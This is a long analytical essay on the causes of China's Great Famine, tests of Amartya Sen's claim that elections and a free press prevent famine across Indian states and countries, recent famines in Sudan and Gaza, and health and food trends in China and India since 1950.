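Kasahara and Li mainly studied grain exports, which more than doubled between 1957 and 1959. To separate the effect of exports from other causes, they relied on differences between crops. China exported more of some crops than others, so a county that specialised in rice or soybeans was more exposed than one that grew potatoes. They predicted exports of each crop from its world price, divided them among counties according to what each had grown two years before, and found that more exposed counties had more deaths. The effect was strongest in counties that were far from a railway and had few party members, probably because provincial officials could not easily check whether people there were short of food.

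They then estimated how many fewer people would have died in 1960 if each factor alone had stayed as it was in 1957.

| Held at its 1957 level | Fewer excess deaths in 1960 |
|---|---|
| Share of the harvest the state took | 61% |
| Size of the harvest | 45% |
| Rule for setting quotas | 27% |
| Grain exports | 15% |
| Weather | 10% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because the causes overlap. A smaller harvest, for instance, does more damage when the state takes a larger proportion of it. The shares also depend on the model. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961* (2017), the figure for exports was 12 per cent. Weather has the smallest share, a tenth of the deaths, which contradicts the party's old explanation that natural disasters caused the famine.

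In a 2005 study, Wei Li and Dennis Yang compared provinces' grain output with the land, labour and other resources that went into it. They attributed 61 per cent of the fall in output to two policies. The government moved resources from farming to industry, and it took so much grain that the remaining farmers were too hungry to work well. According to Fan and colleagues, about 41 million people, a fifth of the farm workforce, left agriculture between 1957 and 1958. Hunger then reduced the next harvest, because starving villagers had eaten some of the seed and could not do a full day's work.

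In an earlier study, published in 2000, Justin Lin and Dennis Yang used provincial death rates to test the effects of both the fall in food output and the state's policy of feeding the cities first. They found that both raised the number of deaths and judged the policy more important. This fits Sen's economics, because townspeople, unlike peasants, had a legal claim to a ration. Nobody disputes that the cities were better fed, but the statistical evidence that favouring them raised the number of deaths is less firm. When Meng and colleagues added urban population to their own test, its effect in the famine years was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

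### The careers of provincial leaders

Provincial leaders who wanted promotion had a reason to send Beijing more grain than their province could spare. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, tried to measure this by comparing full and alternate members of the party's Central Committee. Full members had high status but little prospect of rising further, since few could enter the Politburo. Alternate members ranked just below them and had much more to gain from promotion. Provinces under alternate members handed over about 3 per cent more excess grain, and their excess death rate was about 1.1 per thousand higher. Kung and Chen concluded that a leader's rank could explain 16.83 per cent of the excess death rate.

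That number is no longer usable. In a 2023 notice, the editors of the American Political Science Review warned that *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* may contain errors in its models and indicators that make its core findings unreliable. The original data are unavailable. Kung (2014) had already tested the idea in a better way in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, by comparing leaders who ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership. He again found that alternates took more grain, and that the difference was largest close to the line. This gives the theory some support, but Kung co-wrote the first article, which Dali Yang and two colleagues challenged in 2014. The case histories make it plausible that ambition caused deaths, but nobody has reliably measured how many.

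In 1958, the central government also began assigning counties different grain yield targets based on their location, as Liu and Zhou (2017) describe in *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*. All of the targets seem to have been unrealistically high, so a county leader who reported his true harvest had to admit that he had missed his target.

### Would accurate figures have been enough?

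Li and Yang's study gives the strongest reason to think that accurate figures alone would have saved lives. The leaders moved farmers into industry and left land fallow because they believed they had grain to spare. If they had known the true size of the 1958 harvest that autumn, they could have kept more people in the fields without giving up any of their aims. The quota rule also gives some support to this view, since with a true count before the 1959 collection, officials could at least have spread the burden more evenly.

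But spreading the burden more evenly would not have been enough. Kasahara and Li estimate that deaths in 1960 would have been 6 per cent lower if the state had exported just as much grain but excused the hungriest fifth of counties from supplying it. They would have been 61 per cent lower if the state had taken the same share of the harvest as in 1957. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first scenario redistributes only the burden of supplying grain for export. Even so, preventing most of the deaths required the state to take less grain, which meant giving up some exports, industrial growth or food for the cities. Lin and Yang's result implies the same, because the planners did not need a better harvest report to know that they were feeding the cities first.

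Officials sometimes had accurate information. Fan and colleagues cite the memoirs of Xue Muqiao, then head of the statistics bureau, who advised provincial statisticians to report whatever farm figures would please their leaders, but to keep the genuine ones in case Beijing asked for them. Kung and Zhou (2020), who studied how leaders favoured their home areas during the famine, repeat a story that Xi Zhongxun, a senior official and the father of China's present leader, asked Shaanxi province to send relief grain to his home county. If the story is true, he knew enough about conditions there to seek help. An order to submit better statistics would have changed little while officials had good reason to withhold them. Beijing would have needed inspectors who did not depend on the provinces, or a credible promise not to punish anyone for a bad harvest, and few officials would have believed such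 a promise after Lushan.

When the famine ended, the main change was that the state took less grain. Meng and colleagues report that procurement fell from almost 30 per cent of the harvest in 1960 to about 10 per cent in 1965, and stayed between 6 and 19 per cent for the next twenty years. China imported grain to feed its cities. Planners still set quotas in much the same way, so they could still misjudge a harvest badly, but a village that kept nine tenths of its grain could survive the mistake.

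## Statistical tests across Indian states and across countries

India and China differed in so much besides politics that comparing them cannot show how much newspapers and elections contributed to preventing famine. Researchers have therefore also compared Indian states, which share a constitution and a national government but differ widely in newspaper readership. For comparisons across countries, they have used disaster databases, which list several dozen deadly famines since 1972 under very different governments.

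### Why a politician would help a flooded village

*The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (Besley and Burgess, 2002) gives a self-interested reason for well-fed voters to punish a government that neglects a hungry minority. A farmer whose fields escaped this year's flood may lose them in the next one, so he wants to know whether the government helps. *Mass Media and Political Accountability* (Besley, Burgess and Prat, 2002) gives the example of a region of fifty villages in which a flood hits one. Newspapers let voters in the other forty-nine judge the government's response, which otherwise only the people of the flooded village could see.

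In the formal model, a politician in office faces one election. Some politicians always help disaster victims and some never do. Opportunists help only if it improves their chances of re-election. Voters cannot tell the types apart, but anyone who learns that the politician has helped knows he is not the kind who never does, and votes for him. Vulnerable people who hear nothing stay at home. Everyone else votes out of ideology, whatever he does about the flood. He wins if

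*γσs* + (1 − *γ*)*v* > ½

Here *γ* is the share of citizens who are vulnerable to disaster, *σ* is turnout among them, *s* is the share of them who have learned of his help, and *v* is his share of the ideological vote. He does not know *v* in advance. It is equally likely to fall anywhere between *a* and 2*b* − *a*, so its average is *b*.

The more he helps, the more people hear of it. Let *β* be the share of vulnerable people whom the disaster has hit. When he makes a little more effort, an extra share *p′* of these victims learn of it, and an extra share *q′* of the other vulnerable people. If staying in office is worth *Ω* to him, he keeps adding effort until

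[*γσ* ÷ 2(*b* − *a*)(1 − *γ*)] × [*βp′* + (1 − *β*)*q′*] × *Ω* = 1

The left side is the increase in his chance of re-election from one more unit of effort, multiplied by the value of office. The right side is what he gives up to make that extra effort. More newspapers raise *p′* and *q′*, so he makes more effort. He also makes more effort when turnout among the vulnerable is higher, when there are more of them, and when his expected lead is smaller. A politician who is certain to win or lose makes no effort.

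In an invented example, 40 per cent of citizens are vulnerable, turnout among them is 60 per cent, and the politician's share of the ideological vote could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. One village in fifty is flooded, and he helps it. If nobody elsewhere hears about it, his chance of winning is about 17 per cent. If newspapers carry the news to half the people in the other villages, his chance rises to about 37 per cent, and all of the increase comes from people who received no help themselves.

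### Sixteen Indian states, 1958–92

Besley and Burgess tested the model on yearly records from India's sixteen main states. They measured two kinds of shock, a fall in grain production per head and flood damage to crops, and two kinds of response, the grain each state distributed through its public ration system and its spending on disaster relief. Grain distribution rose after bad harvests and relief spending rose after floods, so they studied those two pairs. In simplified form, their equation for each state and year is:

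response = state effect + year effect + *δ* × shock + *φ* × newspapers + *λ* × (newspapers × shock) + other factors

The state effect removes any lasting difference between, say, Kerala and Bihar, and the year effect removes anything that affected the whole country at once. *φ* measures whether a state becomes more generous in general as its people read more newspapers, and *λ* measures whether it reacts more strongly to the same shock. A stronger reaction to shocks is much better evidence for Sen than general generosity, because a state that is becoming better educated may print more newspapers and also hand out more food every year, without either causing the other. It is harder to see why education alone would make the state respond more to a bad harvest, though better officials might.

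They found both effects. In a state with the median newspaper circulation, a 10 per cent fall in grain production went with a 1 per cent rise in public food distribution. In a state at the 75th percentile, the same fall went with a 2.28 per cent rise. Relief spending after floods also rose more in states with higher circulation. Food distribution still responded more to poor harvests in these states when they used only the part of grain production that extreme rainfall could explain.

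The effect is statistically clear, but the amount of grain was small. An average state produced about 218 kilograms per head a year and distributed about 20. At those averages, a 10 per cent fall in production removes about 22 kilograms per head, and a 2.28 per cent rise in distribution replaces less than half a kilogram. Officials may have sent the extra grain where people needed it most, and the figure leaves out food people bought with wages from relief works. Still, newspapers did not lead states to replace most of a lost harvest through their ration shops.

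The general effect, *φ*, was larger. The coefficients imply that 10 per cent more newspaper circulation went with about 2.6 per cent more public food distribution and 6.9 per cent more relief spending. (The article's text gives increases of 2.4 and 5.5 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in circulation, where "1 per cent" is probably a slip for "10 per cent".) Richer states were no more responsive than poorer ones. States with higher turnout spent more on relief after floods, and states with closer party competition distributed more grain after bad harvests. In election years and the years before them, states distributed about 15 per cent more grain but did not respond more strongly to shocks.

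Besley and Burgess also divided newspapers by language and found a clear effect only for those in languages other than English and Hindi. They reason that regional papers cover local disasters and that poor villagers can read these papers or hear them read aloud. They add that a general factor such as social development would be unlikely to raise the circulation of only these papers.

That reasoning has a gap, because Hindi was the main newspaper language in Bihar, Uttar Pradesh, Madhya Pradesh and Rajasthan. If the effect came from local news in a local language, Hindi papers should have had an effect there too. The result might instead reflect another change in the non-Hindi states. Kerala may also influence the result heavily. Circulation there rose from about 7 copies per 100 people to 32, far more than anywhere else, and the state had the highest turnout and the closest party competition.

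To deal with such doubts, Besley and Burgess predicted each state's circulation from who owned its newspapers, since papers owned by political parties are less credible and sell fewer copies. If ownership has no other connection with relief, any link between predicted circulation and relief should be causal. The effect was still present in this test and was about three times as large. But party ownership may well be associated with a different kind of state government. Ownership also predicted circulation only moderately well, with a test statistic below 6, while econometricians usually want at least 10.

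The study measures relief, not deaths, and compares democratic states with each other. It therefore supports Sen's account of how newspapers and elections work together, but it can't show what would have happened in an Indian state that had neither.

Newspapers can do this only if the government has not bought their silence. Besley and colleagues describe a model by Besley and Prat in which a paper that expects all the others to keep quiet could win a large audience by printing the story. The government must therefore pay each paper as if it were the only one able to break the news, so silencing the press costs more as the number of papers grows. Elections do not guarantee a free press. Of 151 countries that had held an election in the previous five years, 36 were in the lowest two of six categories for press freedom, and only 59 were in the highest two.

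### Thirty-five deadly famines

Sen's claim is about deaths in whole countries. Plümper and Neumayer (2007) carried out the best-known test of it in *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid*, published in *World Development* in 2009. They doubt that every elected government has a reason to act. A government that ignores a famine loses the support of the victims and of people who care about them, but one that acts has to take food or taxes from everyone else. If the victims are few, acting may lose it more votes than it wins. Their example is Bihar in 1966–67.

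A dictator faces the same choice, but because he depends on a small elite, he can look after its hungry members and ignore everyone else. An elected leader needs too many votes to do that, so when he acts he is more likely to help everyone in the stricken area. Foreign food aid makes it cheap for either leader to act, but Plümper and Neumayer expect a democracy to pass more of the aid on to the hungry.

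The dataset covers 130 developing countries from 1972 to 2000. Its roughly 2,400 country-years include 35 famines with recorded deaths. Twenty-three of these killed fewer than 1,000 people, and only five killed 100,000 or more.

| | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Deadly famines | 9 | 26 |
| Average deaths | 43,000 | 82,000 |
| Worst famine | Sudan 1988: 250,000 | Bangladesh 1974: 1.5 million |
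| Average deaths without the worst famine | 17,000 | 25,000 |

These raw figures provide little support for Sen's claim. Democracies made up slightly less than a third of the countries and had about a quarter of the deadly famines. One of the five largest famines happened in a democracy, and one or two would be expected if democracy made no difference.

The averages also depend heavily on Plümper and Neumayer's classification of Bangladesh as an autocracy in 1974. The country had elected a parliament in 1973 and became a one-party state only in 1975. The classification is defensible, since the ruling party had won nearly every seat. But counting Bangladesh as a democracy reverses the comparison, with an average toll of about 190,000 in democracies and 25,000 in autocracies, so the averages are not strong evidence.

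The statistical model does more than compare averages. It estimates how the death toll changes with political rights when income, civil conflict, population, food aid and the share of people affected stay the same:

expected deaths after a one-point rise = expected deaths before × *e*^*c*

For political rights, which Plümper and Neumayer measured on a seven-point scale, *c* is −0.768. Since *e*^−0.768 is 0.46, each extra point was associated with about 54 per cent fewer deaths. On a separate 21-point scale of democracy, each extra point was associated with 14 per cent fewer deaths, but this result was no longer statistically significant in a simpler version of the model.

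Poverty and war mattered at least as much as political rights. An extra $100 of yearly income per head went with about 46 per cent fewer deaths, nearly the same effect as a one-point gain in political rights. Each step up a four-level scale of civil conflict went with about five times as many deaths. The main difficulty with any such comparison is that democracies also tend to be richer and more peaceful. Separating the three influences takes many cases, but the 14 parameters here were estimated from only 35 famines.

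Because famines are rare, a country's record of avoiding them is also less impressive than it looks. If every country faced the average risk in these data, about 1.5 per cent a year, nearly two thirds would go thirty years without a deadly famine by chance.

Some of the errors probably hide part of democracy's benefit. Dictators conceal deaths, and the North Korean famine of the 1990s is missing because the country lacks data on the other variables. The model also holds constant the share of people who need emergency help, which a government keeps down by opening relief works early. Plümper and Neumayer tested whether mistakes in the death tolls would affect their results by randomly changing about 15 per cent of the tolls by up to half, a thousand times. The results barely changed. But random errors are a mild test, because estimates for a single famine can differ threefold and censorship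 pushes the errors in one direction.

Their clearest finding is that, for a given share of people affected, food aid went with a reduction in deaths about four times as strong in democracies as in autocracies. Without aid, the model predicts many deaths in democracies too. This result is less favorable to democracy than Sen's argument, since he expects an elected government to pay for relief itself if it has to. Gamso (2024), in *Food Aid Shocks and Food Insecurity*, offers some support for Sen. He found that when food aid fell sharply, democratic leaders protected their people's food security while authoritarian leaders did not. However, he measured food insecurity, which is far more common than famine.

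Other cross-country results vary with the definition of famine and the choice of control variables, and in some versions the link with democracy disappears. Burchi and Tridico, in *Institutions, Famine and Inequality*, found the link in a group of emerging and developing countries, but found no significant link between democracy and income inequality. Both findings fit Sen's view that elections work better against sudden disasters than against lasting deprivation.

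The famine scholar Alex de Waal looked at freedom of expression instead of elections. In the World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025), he plotted famines against countries' scores for freedom of expression, which run from 0 to 1. Most of the largest famines struck where the score was low, and very few struck countries that scored above their regional average. He concluded that the hypothesis was confirmed. That is too strong, because his graphs do not account for income or war. A government at war often both censors the press and cuts off food, so censorship and famine can occur together without one causing the other. The graphs are more useful for finding exceptions to Sen's claim, three of which have caused most of the argument.

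### Southern Sudan, Malawi and Niger

The 1988 famine in southern Sudan is the strongest case against Sen's claim. Sudan had held an election in 1986, and its press was fairly free until a coup in 1989. The famine killed 250,000 people, so it was clearly substantial. The government was fighting southern rebels, and militias it had armed burned villages and stole cattle.

De Waal explains the famine as one that struck a targeted minority. War had prevented voting in much of the south, and voters in the capital had no reason to fear that the militias would come for them next, so Besley and Burgess's argument about the fifty villages fails here. Plümper and Neumayer add that a government in a civil war may gain from letting its enemies' supporters starve. This explains the famine well, but it doesn't make Sen's claim true as worded. To keep the claim, his defenders have to say either that Sudan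 was not really a democracy, or that elections protect only the people whose votes the government needs. The second version is more useful because those people can be identified before a famine begins.

Malawi was at peace in 2002. Rubin (2008), in *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, points out that it had competing parties, a free press and a government that paid close attention to food security, yet it still had a famine. He blames worsening relations with foreign donors when a weak government depended heavily on them. De Waal notes that the government had almost no freedom in its economic policy. If they are right, the government lacked the means to prevent the famine. Sen assumes that any government that wants to provide famine relief can afford it, but a very poor state that has quarrelled with its donors may be an exception.

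Rubin also used Malawi to test de Waal's earlier theory that people are safest where they have an "anti-famine contract", a political bargain that lets them force the government to keep its promise to prevent famine. Rubin concluded that it could not explain Malawi either. Both theories are mainly about a government's willingness to act, and Malawi's government seems to have been willing.

Scholars disagree about whether Niger had a famine in 2005. Rubin applied a widely accepted definition in *The Niger Famine* and concluded that it did. The harvest had not collapsed, but what people had to sell bought much less grain than before, which is how a famine can start according to Sen's entitlement theory. Ó Gráda suspects that the alarm was inflated. The elected president, Mamadou Tandja, publicly denied that his people were going hungry. He had won re-election about eight months earlier and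 would not face the voters again for years. De Waal suggests that the victims belonged to groups with little political influence.

Both famines were much smaller than southern Sudan's, which De Waal observes was the only famine in the freer countries he first examined to kill at least 100,000 people. Malawi's famine, and Niger's if it counts, therefore contradict only the strongest version of Sen's claim, which rules out even small famines.

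### Sudan and Gaza, 2024–26

The IPC, the international system for classifying food crises, has found famine in two recent wars. In both, warnings reached the whole world while people could still be saved, so neither famine was mainly a failure of information.

Generals have ruled Sudan since a coup in 2021. In April 2023 the army went to war with the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that had helped it take power. The IPC first found famine there in the summer of 2024. The army-led government rejected such findings and withdrew from the IPC that December. The World Food Programme's *Risk of Famine persists* (2026) reports that by May 2026 nearly 19.5 million people, two in five, faced crisis levels of hunger, and more than 825,000 children were at risk of dying from severe malnutrition.

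Conditions in parts of the country then got worse. allAfrica's *Drought and War Push Darfur and Kordofan Towards Famine* (2026) reports an October IPC alert about a severe El Niño drought and relief held back by fighting, restricted access and a lack of money. In two camps for displaced people in South Darfur, 38 and 30.8 per cent of children were acutely malnourished. Both figures pass the IPC's malnutrition test for famine, but that is only one of its three tests. In late November the World Food Programme still described famine as a major risk in parts of the country.

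People disagree about how much the weather is to blame for Sudan's famine. The Somoud Alliance, a coalition of Sudanese civilian politicians, blames the famine on the war, aid restrictions, displacement and ruined livelihoods, according to allAfrica's *Famine in Sudan Is a Product of War, Not a Natural Disaster* (2026). There is a drought, but the IPC had found famine two years before the October alert. Each side in the war accuses the other of starving civilians, and UN experts have accused both.

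Sudan fits Sen's claim, since it has neither an elected government nor a free press. But it is weak evidence for his explanation, because the war might have caused a famine under an elected government too, as war did in 1988. Sen's remedy, wages for public works, also works only if labourers can reach a work site and traders can reach a market. In a besieged town, people may have money but find no food to buy.

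Gaza tests a different limit of the claim that a free press and elections prevent famine. Israel has competitive elections and newspapers that criticize the government, and it controlled most of the food that entered Gaza, but Gazans cannot vote in Israeli elections. They had not elected a parliament of their own since 2006, and Hamas governed the territory when its attack on Israel in October 2023 began the war. In August 2025 the IPC found famine in and around Gaza City.

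Responsibility for the famine in Gaza is disputed. UN officials and aid agencies mainly blamed Israeli restrictions, including a complete blockade on supplies from March to May 2025. De Waal lists Gaza among the famines in which a state targeted a minority. Israel denied that there was a famine, and accused Hamas of stealing aid and the UN of failing to distribute what had entered. The UN said it had no evidence of large-scale theft. But the Israeli government chose to impose the blockade, and better distribution could not have brought in food while the crossings were closed.

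Israeli democracy did not prevent that decision, and Besley and Burgess's condition suggests why. For people who have no vote, the turnout *σ* is zero, so the political reward for helping them is also zero, however many newspapers report their hunger. Israeli voters could still have punished their government on Gazans' behalf, but they would have had to act out of conscience, during a war. The Israeli army also kept foreign reporters out of Gaza except on escorted visits. Sen's wording does not cover the case, because Gaza was not an independent democracy. Ireland in the 1840s and Bengal in 1943 had a similar problem, since both answered to a parliament in London that most of their starving people had no part in electing.

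Food insecurity in Gaza eased after Israel and Hamas agreed to a ceasefire in October 2025, which the United States had pressed for. Arab News' *Food insecurity has improved in Gaza, but the gains are fragile* (2026) reports that the IPC credited the reduction in fighting and Israel's decision to let in more aid. The IPC also said in July 2026 that most of Gaza's 2.1 million people were still not eating adequately. *'Severe conditions in Gaza'?* (Halabi, 2026) reports that COGAT, the Israeli military body that oversees aid to Gaza, rejected the assessment, pointing to the aid that had entered and calling the IPC's methods flawed.

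The improvement may not last. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Two-thirds of Gaza May Face Acute Hunger by Year-end Despite Improvements* (2026) reports that child malnutrition had fallen significantly since the ceasefire, but that aid agencies were cutting deliveries because they were short of money. Much of that money comes from foreign governments, and Gazans cannot vote in those countries either.

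## Health, nutrition and food supply in China and India since 1950

Most people who die from lack of food or basic medical care die in ordinary years rather than in famines, usually as small children. For most of the second half of the twentieth century, India did much worse than China at preventing these deaths.

The table gives rounded UN estimates for life expectancy and child deaths. The stunting figures come from national surveys. A stunted child is too short for its age after long undernourishment or repeated illness. The undernourishment figures are estimates by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) of the share of people whose usual diet has too few calories. Grain per head is the official harvest divided by the population.

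| | About 1950 | 1980 | About 2000 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy, China (years) | 44 | 64 | 72 | 78 |
| Life expectancy, India (years) | 42 | 54 | 63 | 72 |
| Deaths under five per 1,000 births, China | – | 60 | 37 | 6 |
| Deaths under five per 1,000 births, India | – | 170 | 92 | 28 |
| Stunted children, China (%) | – | – | 20 | 5 (2017) |
| Stunted children, India (%) | – | – | 48 (2005–06) | 35.5 (2019–21) |
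| Undernourished people, China (%) | – | – | 7 (2004–06) | below 2.5 |
| Undernourished people, India (%) | – | – | 21.1 (2004–06) | 9.8 (2023–25) |
| Grain output per head, China (kg) | 240 | 325 | 365 | 500 (2024) |
| Grain output per head, India (kg) | 140 | 190 | 190 | 245 (2024–25) |

The early life expectancy figures are uncertain. Sen's 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books put Indian life expectancy at independence at 33, nine years below the UN's estimate for 1950, and some estimates for China in 1949 are as low as 35. FAO's undernourishment series begins only in 2000. Our World in Data's *Share of people who are undernourished* explains that FAO publishes no value below 2.5 per cent because its model is too uncertain at that level, so the true Chinese rate could be anywhere between zero and 2.5 per cent. China's grain series weighs rice in the husk and includes potatoes, while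 India's weighs milled rice. Weighing rice India's way would lower China's latest figure to about 460 kilograms.

China and India had similar life expectancies in 1950, but by 1980 a Chinese baby could expect to live ten years longer than an Indian one. India has since narrowed that gap to six years. An Indian child is still more than four times as likely as a Chinese child to die before the age of five, although the difference in death rates has shrunk from about 110 per thousand births to about 22.

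### A famine's toll every eight years

Sen's claim that India's normal death rate cost as many lives every eight years as the Chinese famine rests on a short calculation. Drèze and Sen set it out for 1986:

extra deaths a year = India's population × (India's death rate − China's death rate)

India had 781 million people and a death rate of 12 per thousand, compared with 7 per thousand in China. India therefore had about 3.9 million more deaths a year than it would have had at China's rate. At that pace, the extra deaths would equal a famine toll of 29.5 million in about seven and a half years.

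The famine's death toll and China's death rate are both open to dispute. Meng and colleagues give a range of 16.5 to 45 million famine deaths. Judith Banister, the demographer who corrected China's death rates for the famine years, put the 1984 rate at about 8 per thousand.

| Famine deaths | Years to match them, at China's official death rate (7) | Years to match them, at Banister's rate (8) |
|---|---|---|
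| 16.5 million | 4 | 5 |
| 30 million | 8 | 10 |
| 45 million | 12 | 14 |

India's statistics also missed some deaths, and counting them would shorten these times. On any of these figures, India matched the famine's death toll in between four and fourteen years, so the comparison holds despite the uncertainty.

A more serious objection is that a crude death rate depends on the age of the population. China now has about 7.8 deaths per thousand people and India about 6.5. By the same formula, China would now have nearly 2 million "extra" deaths a year compared with India, although its people live six years longer, because it has more old people. The two populations were much closer in age in the 1980s, and the calculation can also be checked against child mortality, which avoids the problem. According to Sen, 158 of every thousand Indian children died before the age of five in 1985, compared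 with 50 in China. India had roughly 26 million births a year, so the difference comes to about 2.8 million children a year. That is about 70 per cent of the total, which suggests that the calculation is about right and that most of the extra deaths were among children under five.

The calculation also uses "excess" in two senses. It measures China's famine deaths against China's own earlier death rate, but India's deaths against another country's rate. Compared with its own past, India had no excess deaths, because its death rate had been falling for decades. The Chinese figure therefore counts people killed by a policy, while the Indian one counts people whom a better policy could have saved. Most people would blame a government more for taking grain from starving villages than for failing to build clinics, although the loss to the families is the same.

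From the 1960s to the 1980s, Indians were not safer than Chinese people, even though Indians could vote. The calculation therefore rules out the broader conclusion that readers often draw from Sen's claim about famine, but it doesn't affect the claim itself.

Blaming elections would be just as wrong. Sri Lanka, also a poor democracy, had a life expectancy of 70 in 1985. Kerala, under the same constitution as the rest of India, had a much higher life expectancy than any other Indian state. Many much richer countries where most people could not vote out the government did badly. According to Sen's figures for 1985, Oman had more than twenty times China's income per head but a life expectancy of 54. Life expectancy in South Africa, where the black majority had no vote, was 55. The calculation therefore adds to Sen's argument more than it weakens it. The 3.9 million deaths a year are an estimate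 of how many people died because Indian politics neglected chronic hunger and ill health.

### China under Mao

Most of China's gain in life expectancy came before the market reforms, under the government that had caused the famine. It did not come from more food, since Banister found that China produced about as much grain per head in 1975–77 (305 kilograms) as in 1955–57 (301 kilograms). Between those periods, by the estimates Sen uses, life expectancy fell to the mid-twenties during the famine and then rose to about 65.

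The Chinese state improved health by cheap means. It vaccinated children, organised villagers to clear out flies, rats and parasites, and taught far more children to read. By 1975 it had 1.56 million "barefoot doctors", villagers with a few months of training who treated common illnesses. By 1977 about nine in ten production brigades ran a cooperative scheme that paid for some of their members' treatment.

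In 2015 Kimberly Babiarz and three co-authors tried to separate these causes. They combined provincial yearbooks, public health archives and a 1988 survey of mothers into a record of each province from 1950 to 1980. Rising school enrolment and public health campaigns together were associated with 55 to 70 per cent of the fall in deaths among infants and young children. They call their results exploratory, and provinces that built schools early may have differed in other ways. Even so, the study is the best evidence that the decline under Mao was large and that policy contributed substantially to it.

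A government that cannot get honest reports from below can still do a great deal of good where the remedy is already known and is the same everywhere. This helps explain how the same Chinese officials could run a good vaccination campaign and a disastrous harvest. Beijing did not need any information from a village to know that its children should be vaccinated against smallpox. A county that exaggerated its vaccinations left some children at risk, but one that exaggerated its harvest lost grain it already had.

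### Household farming

After 1978 China adopted the household responsibility system, under which a village production team divided its land among families. Each family owed a fixed amount to the state and the collective and kept or sold whatever else it grew. In the best-known early case, farmers in the village of Xiaogang secretly agreed to divide their land in late 1978. Xiaogang is in Anhui, one of the provinces the famine had hit worst. The provincial leader tolerated such experiments, although party policy still forbade them. The economist Justin Lin reports that 1 per cent of teams had adopted the system in 1979 and 98 per cent by 1983.

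China's grain harvest rose from 305 million tonnes in 1978 to 407 million in 1984. In a 1992 study, Lin compared provinces that had switched to household farming at different times and attributed about half of the growth in crop output to the switch. Extra fertiliser explained much of the rest. By 1985, according to Sen, people in China had about 2,600 calories a day and people in India about 2,190, and much of that gap had opened in the previous few years. Economists still dispute how much of China's later economic growth came from freer markets and how much from state policy.

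The change in who held the grain affected the risk of famine as much as the size of the harvest did. In 1959 villagers ate what the state left them, so their survival depended on whether the central government had accurate figures. A family with its own plot can see how much it has harvested and eat first, without needing anyone to believe its report. It also has other income when the crop fails. Between 1979 and 1986 the number of rural people below a poverty line of 200 yuan a year fell from about 200 million to 70 million.

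### Rural health cover, lost and rebuilt

The collectives had paid for the cooperative medical schemes, and most of the schemes collapsed when the collectives did. The share of brigades or villages with a scheme fell from 90 per cent in 1977 to about 34 per cent in 1985, and the health ministry soon afterwards put it at 5 per cent. The number of barefoot doctors had fallen to 1.25 million by 1984, after which the official yearbooks no longer included a figure for them.

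Sen asked in 1987 whether the loss of medical cover had cost lives, because the official death rate rose by 14 per cent between 1979 and 1983 and in 1986 was still 8 per cent above its 1979 level. He thought the link needed further investigation. In Banister's estimates, life expectancy also fell, from 65.1 years in 1978 to 64.6 in 1984. Her figures show infant deaths falling from 37 to 34 per thousand among boys but rising from 38 to 67 among girls. The one-child limit dates from the same years, and some parents who wanted a son neglected or killed a daughter. Loss of medical cover can't explain why infant deaths rose only among girls. Part of the rise may also reflect better registration of deaths.

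Later official figures suggest that China's life expectancy stalled rather than fell. They put it at 67.8 years in 1981 and 68.6 in 1990, a gain of less than a year over nine years of very fast economic growth. UN estimates start lower and rise faster, but in both sets of figures life expectancy grew much more slowly than the harvest.

The Chinese government began to rebuild rural health insurance in 2003 with the New Rural Cooperative Medical Scheme. Villagers in the poorer provinces at first paid 10 yuan a year each, and the central and local governments each added at least as much. By 2008 the scheme covered more than 90 per cent of the rural population. Adam Wagstaff and colleagues at the World Bank found in 2009 that members saw doctors more often but did not spend less of their own money on treatment. The state later raised its subsidies and merged the scheme with the one for urban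 residents, and basic insurance now covers about 95 per cent of the population.

The gap of some twenty years between the collapse and the repair was not due to ignorance, since the ministry published the collapse in its own statistics. In 2005 researchers at a think tank under the State Council, China's cabinet, said publicly that the health reforms had been basically unsuccessful, but the repair had already begun by then. China's leaders had neglected a slow harm to poor villagers, much as India's had, and a shortage of money was less of an excuse for them.

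Drèze and Sen blame authoritarian politics for the speed of the collapse, since villagers had no way to defend a service the state had decided to abandon. That is plausible, but elected governments also make such cuts. Sri Lanka's elected government reduced its rice subsidies in the 1970s, and the country had fewer medical staff in 1980 than in 1970.

### China's food law, reserves and imports

China now has several defences against a bad harvest that it lacked in 1959. By American government estimates, it holds more than half of the world's stocks of wheat, maize and rice. Nobody outside the government can check this, because China keeps the size of its main reserves secret. In 2021 the Communist Party's disciplinary body began a national campaign against corruption in grain buying and storage, and found that some depot managers had passed off old grain as new or recorded purchases that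 never took place.

China also imported about 158 million tonnes of grain and soya beans in 2024, or some 110 kilograms a head. Soya beans made up two thirds of this, and most of them go into animal feed, so a loss of imports would reduce the supply of pork and cooking oil well before it caused hunger. These imports depend on other governments allowing exports. FAO's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2025* (2025) found that countries restricted exports less during the price rises of 2021–23 than in earlier crises. A war that closed shipping routes would be a greater threat to China's imports than such restrictions.

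China's Food Security Law has been in force since June 2024. It protects farmland, regulates food reserves and makes provincial party committees and governments jointly responsible for food supply. It also orders ministries to monitor risks and set up an early-warning system. Officials owe these duties to the central government, and the law gives hungry families no right to a ration. It also forbids anyone to invent or spread false information about food security. This ban could stop a panic over rumours of a shortage, but it could also deter a villager from posting a video of an empty granary, since officials would decide whether the video was false.

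### Free grain and short children in India

India's National Food Security Act of 2013 gives up to three quarters of rural people and half of urban people a legal right to 5 kilograms of grain each a month. The grain at first cost 1 to 3 rupees a kilogram and has been free since 2023. The poorest households get 35 kilograms a month. Around 800 million people receive the grain. The Act also provides for school meals, public records and local complaints officers.

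Chronic hunger usually gets little attention in Indian politics, but the National Food Security Act of 2013 is a partial exception. In 2001 a civil liberties group asked the Supreme Court to act on reports of starvation in Rajasthan while government warehouses were overflowing. The court ordered every state to serve a cooked lunch in its primary schools, and over the next decade it turned several other food schemes into legal rights. Campaigners had drawn attention to chronic hunger by linking it to starvation, which is more sudden and shocking. Parliament passed the Act the year before a general election, which the governing party still lost heavily.

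The Act leaves out many people because the government still sets the number of ration places by the 2011 census. Jean Drèze and the economist Reetika Khera estimated in 2020 that this excluded more than 100 million people. A family can also lose its rations through an administrative error, as Santoshi Kumari's did.

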